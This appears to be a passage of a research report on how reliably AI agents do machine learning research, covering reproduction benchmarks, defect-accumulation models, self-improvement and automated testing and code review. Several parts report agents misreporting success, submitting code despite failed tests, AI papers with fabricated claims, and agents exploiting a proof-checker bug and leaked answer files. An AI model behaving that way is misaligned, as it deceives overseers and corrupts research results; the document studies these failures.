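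The age of the models is a bigger reason for caution, because newer Claude models completed far more chains in BOBA-Bench than Claude Opus 4.8 did. METR's researchers also conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). It is unclear whether research judgement has improved as fast as coding.

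### Reproducing published results

A new research question has no known answer against which to check an agent's result. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by asking agents to reproduce results from 100 papers published at NeurIPS in 2025. For each paper, they chose one number in advance, from the experiment that needed the fewest resources while still supporting the central claim. For one paper, the agent had to run the experiment itself and get close enough to the reported 79.42% accuracy at classifying satellite images.

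The agents received the paper and whatever its authors had released, which determined how much they had to build.

| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | run the experiment | 41% |
| Code and data | train the model first | 27% |
| No code | write the method from the paper's description | 15% |

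Across four agents, only 73 of 400 attempts (18%) succeeded. The agents often got partial results. When they had to train the model, the two best got at least a partial result on about two thirds of the papers.

The agents knew the number they were supposed to get, so an agent could have copied it. The researchers therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 trace every reported number to the program run that produced it. The model treated the claims in each agent's final report as unverified, and a copied number scored zero. Three people also graded all but four of the attempts without seeing the model's scores. The model's verdicts on which attempts had succeeded had an F1 score of 0.82 when measured against theirs. This is good agreement, but some individual verdicts are probably wrong.

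Failed attempts used on average 29% of their budgeted computing time, so a shortage of time does not explain most of the failures. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to write the method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. An agent could have used those numbers as a test oracle. For example, if its baseline model scored 60% where the paper reported 75%, the gap would have shown that something was wrong before the agent added the new method.

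Salunkhe and colleagues also cite an earlier effort in which people reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code. That is far above the agents' 15%, but the papers were different and the comparison doesn't account for how long each attempt took. Even a perfect agent might not reach 100%, because a published number can be wrong or the paper can omit something essential.

The benchmark also leaves out the strongest agents. It tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2, all in a simple agent program, but no Claude, GPT or Gemini models, which would probably do better. On CORE-Bench, an older benchmark where agents rerun code already known to work, recent models succeed almost every time. Reproducing a result is still hard when the code is missing or was written for different machines.

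### Noticing a problem and then ignoring it

An agent may also detect a flaw but fail to act on it. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 203 life-science tasks. Much of the work in these tasks, such as cleaning data and choosing analysis settings, resembles work in machine learning.

| Level | Number of tasks | Share of evaluations with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
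| Decide whether data is fit to use | 79 | 60.8% |
| Run an analysis and check it | 102 | 34.2% |
| Propose and defend a hypothesis | 22 | 0.6% |

The researchers planted defects in some of the datasets, left others clean, and gave agents the same instructions for both. An agent that calls every dataset suspicious therefore loses points on the clean ones.

One of the analysis tasks contains a silent fault similar to those in machine learning code. The agent has to find the regions of a genome that carry a certain chemical mark. The mark covers broad regions, but the usual software's default setting is for narrow ones. With that setting, the program runs normally and its output looks complete, but it splits the broad regions into fragments and underestimates their total size.

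Agents lost points for rejecting sound data and for recognising problems but leaving them out of their conclusions. The second failure resembles one in BOBA-Bench, where agents sometimes submitted code as finished although their own tests had failed. Better error detection would not have been enough to prevent these last two failures, because the agents already had evidence of the problems.

The share of perfect scores is a strict measure. GPT-6 Astra, the highest-ranked model, averaged 86, 77 and 73 out of 100 on the three levels, so it usually got most of a task right. The shares in the table also include GPT-4.1, a much older model that scored 40 overall. The top level also rewards novelty, and 47% of the 94 hypotheses that agents submitted earned no credit for it, so the 0.6% does not mean that nearly all the hypotheses were false.

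### Papers written by AI systems

Some AI systems carry out the whole research process, from idea to finished paper. *MLReplicate*, a 2026 benchmark that Salunkhe and colleagues summarise, graded 45 manuscripts by six such systems. An automated reviewer accepted ten of them. Human reviewers then read those ten, and 59% of their reviews reported fabricated or unsupported claims. This percentage counts reviews, not papers, so several reviewers may have objected to the same claim. Nobody checked the underlying experiments, so the figure leaves out faults visible only in the code.

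*Into the Unknown*, from Carnegie Mellon University, found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-written papers, or 84%. A paper with a defect can still reach a correct conclusion, so the 84% figure doesn't measure how many findings are false.

Automated reviewers are a poor substitute for checking the work. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a test of Agent Laboratory in which language models gave its papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while people gave the same papers 3.8. Language models judged between 14% and 82% of papers from another system, AI-Researcher, to be comparable to human work, depending on the model.

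Human peer review is noisy too. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, as Kirgis and colleagues note. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted. One accepted paper is therefore weak evidence that a system does reliable research.

AI reviewers rated the work more favourably in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), where agents both chose and answered the research questions. Two models each reviewed the five resulting papers twice. Their average scores out of 5 were 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness, 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty, and 2.6 and 2.0 for generality. These scores are consistent with agents doing careful work on unambitious questions. But the reviewers had only the paper and web search, and Luo and colleagues found that a reviewer with only the paper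 did about as well as guessing at detecting problems such as data leakage.

Agents' own reports of success are also unreliable. An August 2026 survey describes a case from EviBound, a project on making research agents back up their claims, where agents claimed eight successes and checks verified none of them. Eight is too few to estimate a rate, and a missing file can make a real success impossible to verify. But the organisers of a 2026 challenge to reproduce papers from ICML, another large machine learning conference, took the problem seriously enough to tell their AI judge not to trust the agents' assessments of their own work. They also checked every claim that a paper was wrong.

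AI agents do not always produce false reports. In the shadow evaluations, the agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and one provided a script that reproduced all its results. Whether an agent reports accurately may depend largely on the model, the instructions and whether the agent expects someone to check its work. Kirgis and colleagues had told their agents that this was an evaluation based on the NeurIPS review criteria.

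### Results that a machine can check

Agents have a much stronger record in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Many of the proofs came with formal versions, written in a language that a proof-checking program can read.

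The checker starts from a small set of basic rules and confirms that every step follows from them or from earlier steps. It rejects the proof if a step is wrong or missing. People don't have to trust the model that wrote the proof or follow its reasoning, but they have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they care about. That statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

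OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of their release, after a sign error undermined one argument and other work that depended on it. It revised 14 more the same day and made further corrections later in October, according to The Rundown AI. A proof checker would reject a proof that relied on a wrong sign, so the error was presumably in an argument that had not been fully formalized. The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the manuscripts, but that figure excludes errors that were less serious or not found within a day.

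Here too, a mistake spread to later work built on it, but mathematicians could identify and withdraw the manuscripts that used the faulty argument. In machine learning, a fault in shared code can affect many experiments to different degrees, and researchers may have to rerun them to find out which conclusions still hold.

Tasks with a measurable target fall between formal proofs and open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have beaten human experts at some of these, including speeding up the training of small language models and using weaker models to train stronger ones. In these tasks, the agent can try something, get a score and try again.

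| Task | What decides success | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem formally | a proof checker examines every step | the formal statement may differ from the intended one |
| Train a model to a target loss faster | measured loss and time | luck, or a fault in the code that measures the loss |
| Reproduce a published result | comparison with the published number | the agent may get the right number for the wrong reason |
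| Answer an open research question | expert judgement | experts may miss faults in the code or disagree about the evidence |

A measured score is a weaker check than a formal proof because it covers only the runs someone carried out, and a faulty program can produce a good score. Selecting experiments by score can therefore favour faulty code, whereas searching for a proof that passes the checker does not favour false theorems.

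As in program repair, the chance that an accepted result is correct depends on how many wrong attempts pass the check. Suppose an agent is right once in 100 attempts. If the check accepts 1% of the wrong attempts, about half of the accepted results are correct. A proof checker accepts almost no wrong attempts, so nearly everything it accepts is correct, and the agent's 99 failures only use up computing time.

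AI researchers can use proof checkers to verify some of their claims, such as that a faster algorithm always gives the same answer as a slower one. But whether a new optimiser trains better models depends on the data, the settings and the hardware, so researchers have to run the experiment rather than rely on a formal proof.

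## Whether accumulated errors would slow or distort AI research

Agents that write much of the code for AI research will leave some mistakes in it that nobody notices at first. Finding and fixing these mistakes takes time, and any that stay hidden can make results wrong. Which effect is larger depends on how mistakes build up over hundreds or thousands of changes.

### If errors were independent

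If each change has the same chance *p* of failing, regardless of what happened before, the chance that *n* changes all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 20 changes, that is 54% if *p* is 3% and 29% if *p* is 6%. Agents in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* failed about 3% to 6% of requests, and the formula roughly matches the share of chains they completed without a failure.

The assumption that failures are independent fits less well when agents try the same chain again. Agents completed 51% of chains on average, so if attempts were independent, at least one of eight should succeed more than 99% of the time, but the actual figure was 71%. On their first attempt, all ten models failed the same 16% of chains and all ten completed another 16%. If failures were independent, fewer than one of the 280 chains should have had either result. An agent that retries a hard change, or passes it to another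 model, will therefore often fail again.

### Whether the failure rate stays constant

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied a similar formula to METR's tests of agents on 170 tasks in software, machine learning and related fields. Ord measured a task's length by the time a person would need for it, and assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time. Each agent then has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. It would reach 80% success only on tasks of up to 19 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of up to 52 seconds.

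The prediction was roughly right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on 50% of 59-minute tasks and 80% of 15-minute ones. Similarly, an agent that fails 3% of changes has a half-life of about 23 changes, meaning it has about a 50% chance of making that many without a failure.

Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis of METR's data. The analysis used a more flexible formula for the success rate, exp(−(*t*/*λ*)ᵏ), where *t* is the task's length and *λ* sets the scale. The hazard rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

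A falling hazard rate would help long research projects, because an agent that had survived the early stages would become less likely to fail. But it would make the agent worse at short tasks. With a *k* of 0.6, the agent in the example would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about three seconds. METR's curve fits the data about as well and gives a task length about 20 times greater, so Ord considers such estimates deeply uncertain.

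*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that these curves cannot show that the hazard falls within a task, because differences between tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. Agents will complete 70% of one-hour tasks and 53% of two-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, agents would complete 49% of the two-hour tasks, so the hazard seems to fall although it is constant within every task.

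Comparing repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations, and Zhao found no evidence in METR's data that the hazard falls. That analysis assumes that the early steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short task. Zhao tested this assumption by giving language models chains of simple sums in which each result feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 72% when it had 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When the model got the second half as a separate task, its error rate returned to about the short-task level, but it had to be given the correct result of the first half.

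Other evidence on long tasks is mixed. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B succeeded on 76% of short tasks and 22% of tasks about four times as long, where a constant failure rate predicts 33%. But the average for all ten models fell only from 76% to 51%, less than a constant failure rate would suggest. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of 10,664 runs, found that success fell steadily with length on every task that was not trivial for the model. It warns that an agent that looks reliable over eight steps may be close to useless over 32.

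### How defects accumulate

In Ord's model, a failure ends the attempt. In software, developers usually keep building on a mistake until someone finds it, so a model of how errors accumulate has to count defects that no one has found yet.

Let *p* now be the chance that a change introduces a defect, and *c* the catch rate of the checks. Each change then adds *p*(1 − *c*) latent defects on average. Let *r* be the chance, at each later change, that someone finds and repairs a given latent defect. If there are *L* latent defects, each change removes *rL* of them on average. The number stops rising when additions equal removals:

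*L* = *p*(1 − *c*) / *r*

In an illustrative case, 5% of changes introduce a defect, checks catch 60% of these defects, and each remaining defect has a 1% chance of repair at each change. The number of latent defects then levels off at 0.05 × 0.4 ÷ 0.01 = 2. It rises slowly, to about 1.3 after 100 changes and 1.9 after 300. Even one defect in a shared scoring routine can affect every experiment that uses it.

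Existing defects may also make new ones more likely. Suppose each one raises the fault rate by a fraction *a* of its starting value *p*₀, so that *p* = *p*₀(1 + *aL*). A defect then causes *p*₀*a*(1 − *c*) further defects at each change and lasts for 1/*r* changes on average. Over its lifetime it causes

*p*₀*a*(1 − *c*) / *r*

further defects. This works like the reproduction number of a disease. Below 1, the number of defects levels off, and above 1, it keeps growing.

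| *p*₀ | *c* | *r* | *a* | Further defects caused by each defect | Latent defects in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 1% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5% | 60% | 1% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5% | 60% | 1% | 1 | 2 | keeps growing |
| 5% | 90% | 1% | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5% | 60% | 3% | 1 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 1% | 60% | 1% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.67 |

The last three rows show that better checks, faster repair or more careful agents can each stop the growth.

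In practice, the number of defects would not keep growing. In the growing case, the formula gives a fault rate of 100% after about 236 changes. If each change can add only one defect, the number of defects would then level off at 40. Long before that, the team would probably notice that nothing worked and spend more time on repairs or go back to an older version. The danger is greater if the defects do not visibly break anything.

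### How realistic the numbers are

There is direct evidence for *p*, but its value depends heavily on the code and on whether agents run the tests. The 3% to 6% from BOBA-Bench counts only mistakes that remained after agents checked their own work, while the 16% to 45% from *TensorBench* is for harder changes that agents were told not to test.

The evidence for *a* is weaker. In BOBA-Bench, the odds that an agent failed a new request rose by a factor of 1.7 to 2.3 with each additional unrepaired defect. Taken at face value, that puts *a* at roughly 0.7 to 1.3, above the 0.5 at which defects start to multiply in the example. But some of the increase arises because difficult projects have both more defects and harder requests. In the comparison that held the requests fixed, one unnoticed mistake still roughly doubled the failure rate on average.

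A defect might do harm even in a large codebase, where most changes are nowhere near it. The gap in BOBA-Bench was still 14 to 26 percentage points when the new request did not touch the code of the failed one, though these estimates are very uncertain and the projects were small.

The models repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed during a chain. A typical failure had about ten later requests in which an agent could have repaired it, so *r* would be roughly 1.5% to 4% per request. Older defects were probably less likely to be repaired, because most repairs came within one or two requests of the failure.

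With a fault rate of 5% after the agent's own checks, an *a* of 1 and an *r* of 3%, each defect would cause about 1.7 others. An agent working without outside checks could therefore be above the threshold. Chains of 20 requests are too short to test this. At these rates, the model predicts about 1.2 latent defects by the end of a chain, compared with about 0.8 if *a* were 0.25, in which case the number would eventually level off.

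### Errors as a limit on the pace

One view is that errors will limit how fast AI can improve itself, because a system can only build on improvements that it can recognise. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the signals a system can use to judge whether it has improved. Formal proofs are the most reliable, followed by running the code, another model's judgement, and the system's own confidence. The survey found that systems with more reliable signals had shown stronger self-improvement, though it calls this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law.

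The survey also describes an experiment in which models criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, but it rose again after a single outside check in the third round. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because revisions also add less when an answer is already good.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), argues that self-improvement could stall or degenerate if evaluation does not keep up. Evaluating advanced AI takes a large amount of complex software, which can contain bugs. In one case the report describes, agents were trying to prove mathematical conjectures when one found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, although some objected and tried to alert the organisers.

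Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, provides a way to calculate how errors could weaken the feedback from AI to AI research. The model has three main quantities:

- *G* is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later AI research. Burtsev calls this *a*.
- *χ* is the share of that gain that survives evaluation, integration and training, and reaches the next system.
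- *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder.

Each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if *R* = *χG*/*σ* is above 1, and the effect fades if *R* is below 1. Errors lower *χ* when an agent's work fails evaluation, and they should also lower it when faulty work passes, since an improvement that isn't real can't help the next system. With *G* at 3 and *σ* at 1, a fall in *χ* from 0.5 to 0.3 would reduce *R* from 1.5 to 0.9. In the basic model, spending more on research speeds up progress but does not change *R*.

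Time spent finding and repairing errors also matters because it lengthens each cycle. If a cycle takes time *τ*, the effect of an improvement can grow at a rate of at most ln *R*/*τ*, however much research the lab does. With an *R* of 1.5 and two cycles a year, the effect could grow by a factor of at most 2.25 a year. If debugging doubled the length of a cycle, that limit would fall to 1.5 a year.

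Nobody has measured these quantities well enough to know their values for AI research. In Burtsev's scenarios, the time from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI is 53 years with a *G* of 0.5 and under six months with a *G* of 15. In the 53-year scenario, *R* never reaches 1, but progress continues, and AI's help with research still makes human-level AI arrive almost three years earlier.

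Some evidence also suggests that systems can find faults in their own evaluation. Chen, Wang and Qu describe A-Evolve-Training, which ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter language model over several weeks without human help. Partway through, its internal score kept rising while an external one did not. The system noticed the difference and began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign. It finished eighth of roughly 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard. This is one case, though, and the system could make the comparison only because people had supplied an external score.

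### Why errors might fade

The limit may also move quickly, as the rapid improvement of Claude models on BOBA-Bench suggests. Running checks can be very cheap. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* estimates that one run of the hidden tests costs about a tenth of a cent and typically takes 16 or 17 seconds, while the agents' work on a chain of 20 requests cost between $9 and $22 on average, depending on the model. The test cost excludes writing and maintaining the tests, which is usually the expensive part because someone has to know what the right answer is.

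Reducing errors per change may not reduce the number of latent defects, because *r* is also a rate per change. If agents make ten times as many changes a month while people still find the same share of old defects each month, the chance of repair per change, *r*, falls by a factor of about ten. *p* then has to fall tenfold as well to keep the number of defects the same. The problem becomes much smaller if agents also get better at finding old defects.

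Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* is the main evidence that agents do not automatically become more reliable as they become more capable. It covers 15 agents on two benchmarks, one of general assistant tasks and one of simulated customer service. Its 12 measures include whether an agent gets the same result each time, whether rewording the instructions changes the result, and whether the agent's confidence predicts its success. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only a little. On the assistant tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

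Agents were especially poor at recognising their own failures. On one benchmark, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. This makes defects harder to catch, because people who cannot check everything need to know which results are most likely to be wrong.

The finding does not show that agents break code as often as they used to. The researchers designed the measures so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise them, and neither benchmark tests software development or AI research. The newest models in the tracker are also several releases old.

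In *New Paper*, a post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give three reasons their view could be wrong. Their choice of measures is partly subjective. Accuracy might become high enough that the remaining failures don't matter. And the improvement may not be slow in absolute terms, since a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They doubt the line will stay straight, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as from 90% to 99%.

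By one estimate, agents that work alone on high-stakes tasks need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. If an agent makes 1,000 changes and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that all of them succeed is 37% at 99.9% accuracy per change and 99% at 99.999%.

### How errors could distort research without slowing it

Researchers check some properties of an AI system far more often than others. They measure its capabilities constantly, so they have a good chance of noticing a fault that makes a model worse at coding. But an agent might reorganise the program that removes dangerous chemistry texts from the training data, and the new version might skip one type of file. That fault would barely change the model's loss, so nobody would have a reason to look for it.

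The accumulation model shows how large the difference could be. Suppose that 5% of changes introduce a defect that worsens the loss, and another 5% introduce one that weakens a safety property. Frequent checks catch 90% of the defects that affect the loss, and each one missed has a 5% chance of repair per change. The safety property is rarely tested, so checks catch only 10% of its defects, and each one missed has a 0.2% chance of repair per change. Even if defects do not cause further defects, the code would end up with about 0.1 latent defects that affect the loss and 22.5 that affect safety. Capabilities could then keep improving at nearly full speed while the safety property got steadily worse.

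Some evidence supports the general pattern. At the company that Tran and colleagues studied, AI-written code passed its tests but used more processor time and memory. There is much less evidence about safety. Chen, Wang and Qu cite one paper on AI systems becoming less safe as they improve themselves, with no attacker involved, and note that only 60 of the 1,250 papers are about theory, limits and safety. They also describe a problem that better tests would not solve, in which a system keeps improving on a sound measure after the question is no longer worth answering.

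If a developer tests a safety property on every change, faults in it should be about as short-lived as faults in capabilities. But some safety properties are hard to test this way because they concern rare situations or behaviour that nobody has thought to look for.

Evaluation code can contain faults too. Princeton University's tracker originally used a consistency formula that gave a score of zero to any task where an agent's runs did not all have the same outcome. An agent that succeeded in four runs out of five therefore scored 0, while the corrected formula gives 0.36. Four readers reported the mistake.

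The researchers also found that agents could find the answers to the assistant tasks in a file that the test software left accessible and on websites that hosted copies. Other faults made the agents look worse than they were. For example, a missing software component made them fail every task that involved a spreadsheet. Nobody has shown that a code change introduced any of these faults, so they may not be regressions, but a regression in an evaluation could have the same effects.

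Faults like these can also slow research, because once someone finds them, researchers have to repeat the affected measurements and reconsider any work that relied on them. How much they lose depends on how much the fault affected their conclusions. After Princeton's researchers made their corrections and added newer models, their main finding was still that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

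## Checking a code change before it is merged

A defect usually does the least harm if someone catches it before other work builds on it. In the accumulation model, raising the catch rate from 60% to 90% stopped defects from multiplying. Developers can catch more defects by running the right tests, writing better ones, reviewing each change, or proving that the code is correct.

### Choosing which tests to run

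The test suite of a small research codebase may take only a minute, in which case the agent should run all of it. In a large project the suite can take hours. Regression test selection saves time by running only the tests that a change could affect. It cannot catch a fault that the full suite would miss, and it also misses a fault if it leaves out the test that would have caught it.

TDAD, the tool that Alonso and colleagues built, selects tests for coding agents:

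1. It reads a project's Python code without running it and records which functions call each other, which files import which, and which tests seem to belong to which code. It finds many of the tests by name, matching `test_cart.py` to `cart.py`, for example.
2. It scores each test by how closely it is connected to a source file. A direct test of the code scores about 0.97 out of 1, and a test that merely imports the file scores about 0.49.
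3. It writes the matches to a text file.
4. After editing the code, the agent looks up the changed files in that list, runs the matching tests and repairs what it broke.

The map cut the share of broken tests from 6.08% to 1.82%, though two tasks accounted for most of the drop. Alonso and colleagues also told the agent to follow test-driven development, in which a programmer writes a failing test and then the code that makes it pass, but did not tell it which existing tests were relevant. The share of broken tests rose to 9.94%. The researchers think the long instructions crowded out information about the code, and that the agent attempted more ambitious changes without knowing what they might break.

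A few patches also explain this result. With the instructions, four patches that failed every existing test account for 683 of the 799 broken tests. Without the instructions, the agent submitted no patch for two of those four tasks. The number of patches that broke at least one test barely changed, at 25 with the instructions and 26 without. The agent ran a small model with limited room for instructions, so a leading model might not have this problem.

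The map takes few resources to make and use. The agent solved 29 of 100 tasks with the map and 31 without it, and submitted no patch for 26 tasks with the map and 14 without it. In a smaller experiment with another model, the map raised the number of solved tasks from six to eight out of 25, and the agent broke nothing with or without it. Neither experiment included an agent that ran the full test suite, so they do not show how many faults the selected tests missed. The map cannot record connections that exist only while a program runs, such as the link between a training script and the model named in its settings file.

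### Writing stronger tests

An ordinary test checks one example, whereas for a property-based test the programmer writes a rule that should hold for every valid input, and a program searches for an input that breaks it. For gradient accumulation, the rule could be that splitting a batch differently does not change its loss. Random splits would soon include micro-batches with different numbers of tokens, which would expose an averaging error that does not show up when the token counts are equal.

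*Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent from Anthropic that proposes such rules itself. The agent reads the code and its documentation, then writes and runs the tests. It then considers whether a failing test is itself wrong and whether a passing test checks anything worthwhile.

The agent produced 984 bug reports on more than 100 Python packages. The researchers checked 50 of them and judged that 56% described valid bugs and 32% were both valid and worth reporting. Claude Opus 4.1 then ranked all the reports. Among the top-scoring ones, 86% were valid and 81% were also worth reporting.

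One bug was in NumPy, a library for numerical computing. A function that should return only positive random numbers sometimes returned negative ones. This kind of silent fault could distort an experiment. The agent found the bug, but its proposed fix was wrong.

These percentages do not show what share of the bugs the agent caught, because nobody knows how many it missed. The bugs were already in the packages, so the study also does not measure how well the method catches new regressions. Checking the reports took a lot of human time. In a later round, expert reviewers spent an average of an hour on each bug.

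The rule can also be wrong or too weak. The agent reported that a function for finding the date of Easter sometimes returned a date that wasn't a Sunday, but the function's maintainers said this was intended because of differences between calendars. The post's example test for a sorting function requires only that each item is no larger than the next, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass.

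Mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is. A tool plants small faults in the program, called mutants, and counts how many make at least one test fail. Take the corrected shipping function, which accepts parcels of up to 30 kg and has tests for parcels of 5 kg and 25 kg:

| Planted fault | Does a test fail? |
|---|---|
| The limit is 20 kg | yes, the 25 kg test |
| The function rejects a parcel of exactly 30 kg | no |
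| There is no limit | no |

The tests catch one of the three planted faults. Adding tests for 30 kg and 31 kg would catch the other two. This method can take a lot of computing time, because the simplest version runs the whole suite once for each mutant. With 1,000 mutants and a one-minute suite, that takes nearly 17 hours on one machine. Some mutants do not change the program's behaviour, so no test can catch them. Small planted faults may also differ from an agent's real mistakes, such as misunderstanding the request.

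Differential testing runs the old and new versions of the code on the same inputs and compares the results. It suits refactoring well because nobody has to write down expected values, but it misses any fault that both versions share.

### Tests that Meta generates for each change

*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, a 2025 paper, distinguishes between two uses of generated tests. Hardening tests pass now and guard against later mistakes, while catching tests aim to fail on the change that a developer has just submitted. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system that combines mutation and differential testing to produce catching tests:

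1. A language model infers the purpose of a change from its code, title and summary, and lists ways in which it could go wrong.
2. The system plants each possible mistake in the old version of the program.
3. It generates tests that pass on the old version and fail on the version with the planted mistake.
4. It runs those tests on the developer's actual change. If one fails, the change has probably altered existing behaviour.

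Of the tests generated with information about the change, 6.4% passed on the old code and failed on the new, compared with 0.8% to 2.0% of the tests generated without that information.

Most of these failures came from bad tests or intended changes, so the team used language models and fixed rules to filter the failures. The language models cut human review by about 70%. One rule treats any difference in behaviour as suspicious if the change is meant to be a refactoring.

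The team contacted engineers about 41 suspected faults. Eight were real, and four of those would have caused serious failures in production. The team asked engineers in a short message whether a particular difference was expected, so they did not have to read a test. Dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes at most. At five minutes each, the 33 false alarms would have taken under three hours.

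The system generates many tests for each fault it finds, so Meta runs it overnight on spare computers and only on changes that another model rates as risky. About 8 in 41 of its warnings were right. Becker and colleagues do not know how many faults the system missed, so the share of faults it catches is unknown.

### What AI reviewers catch

A reviewer can notice problems that no test covers, such as a missing feature. An AI reviewer that can run the code can observe what the program does instead of inferring it from the changed lines. In the refactoring example, where a renamed method overrode another one, a reviewer who sees only those lines might not know that the parent class already had a `discount()` method. Running a guest order would show that the price had changed from 50 to 45.

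Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, tested GPT-5 as a reviewer of code changes at OpenAI. When it saw only the changed lines, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could also read the whole codebase and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. The comparison added both abilities at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from running code.

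OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes a checking agent that starts the changed program, uses it as a customer would, and posts its commands and their output so that people can check the evidence for its verdict. Running the code doesn't help a reviewer who misunderstands what it should do. This may be why reviewers in BOBA-Bench barely beat guessing even though they could run code.

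The best of the nine AI reviewers in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) detected only about a third of known defects. A reviewer can catch more by commenting more often, but people may stop reading if too many comments are wrong. OpenAI deliberately accepted a lower catch rate to avoid this. By its reasoning, a comment is worth making if

*p* × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm)

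is above zero, where *p* is the chance that the comment is right. Suppose catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The reviewer should then comment whenever *p* is above about 21%. If a missed bug would ruin a week of experiments, even a much less certain comment would be worthwhile.

AI and human reviewers also comment on different things. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared their comments on instruction files for coding agents. Formatting accounted for 19.0% of AI comments and 2.8% of human comments, while missing content accounted for 5.4% of AI comments and 24.6% of human comments. In 109 of the 139 cases where both reviewed the same AI-written file, people raised a concern that the AI had missed. In a separate test, three AI reviewers found between 1.3% and 3.9% of 1,912 concerns that people had raised.

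These low figures probably do not apply to program code. An AI reviewer cannot run an instruction file to check it. The test also gave the AI credit only for raising the same concerns as people, not for finding problems they had missed.

Developers seem to find AI reviews useful, but less so than human ones. At OpenAI, 46% of the AI reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions, significantly less than the rate for human suggestions. The adopted AI suggestions also added more code and complexity than the human ones. Neither measure shows what share of problems the reviewers catch, because an author can accept a bad suggestion or ignore a good one.

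### What happens when review volume doubles

At the company studied by He et al., the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved about twice as many changes without comment as before. Some of these reviewers may have read the changes carefully, but the records don't show whether they did. After the company began its push for AI use, pull requests labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer than comparable ones to go from first human review to merging.

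Adding an AI reviewer does not necessarily reduce human reviewers' workload. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, and 14% more comments on each, after projects adopted GitHub Copilot's reviewer. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, a gap that human bottlenecks might also explain.

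The position paper *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that companies should hand code review over to agents. It claims that people cannot easily find the errors in AI-written code by reading a list of changed lines, and that they can't keep up with the amount of code. The evidence on volume supports the second claim. But agents are not adequate reviewers just because human reviewers are overloaded, and agents that miss two thirds of known defects are a weak replacement. A fair test would give people and agents the same faulty changes and the same amount of time.

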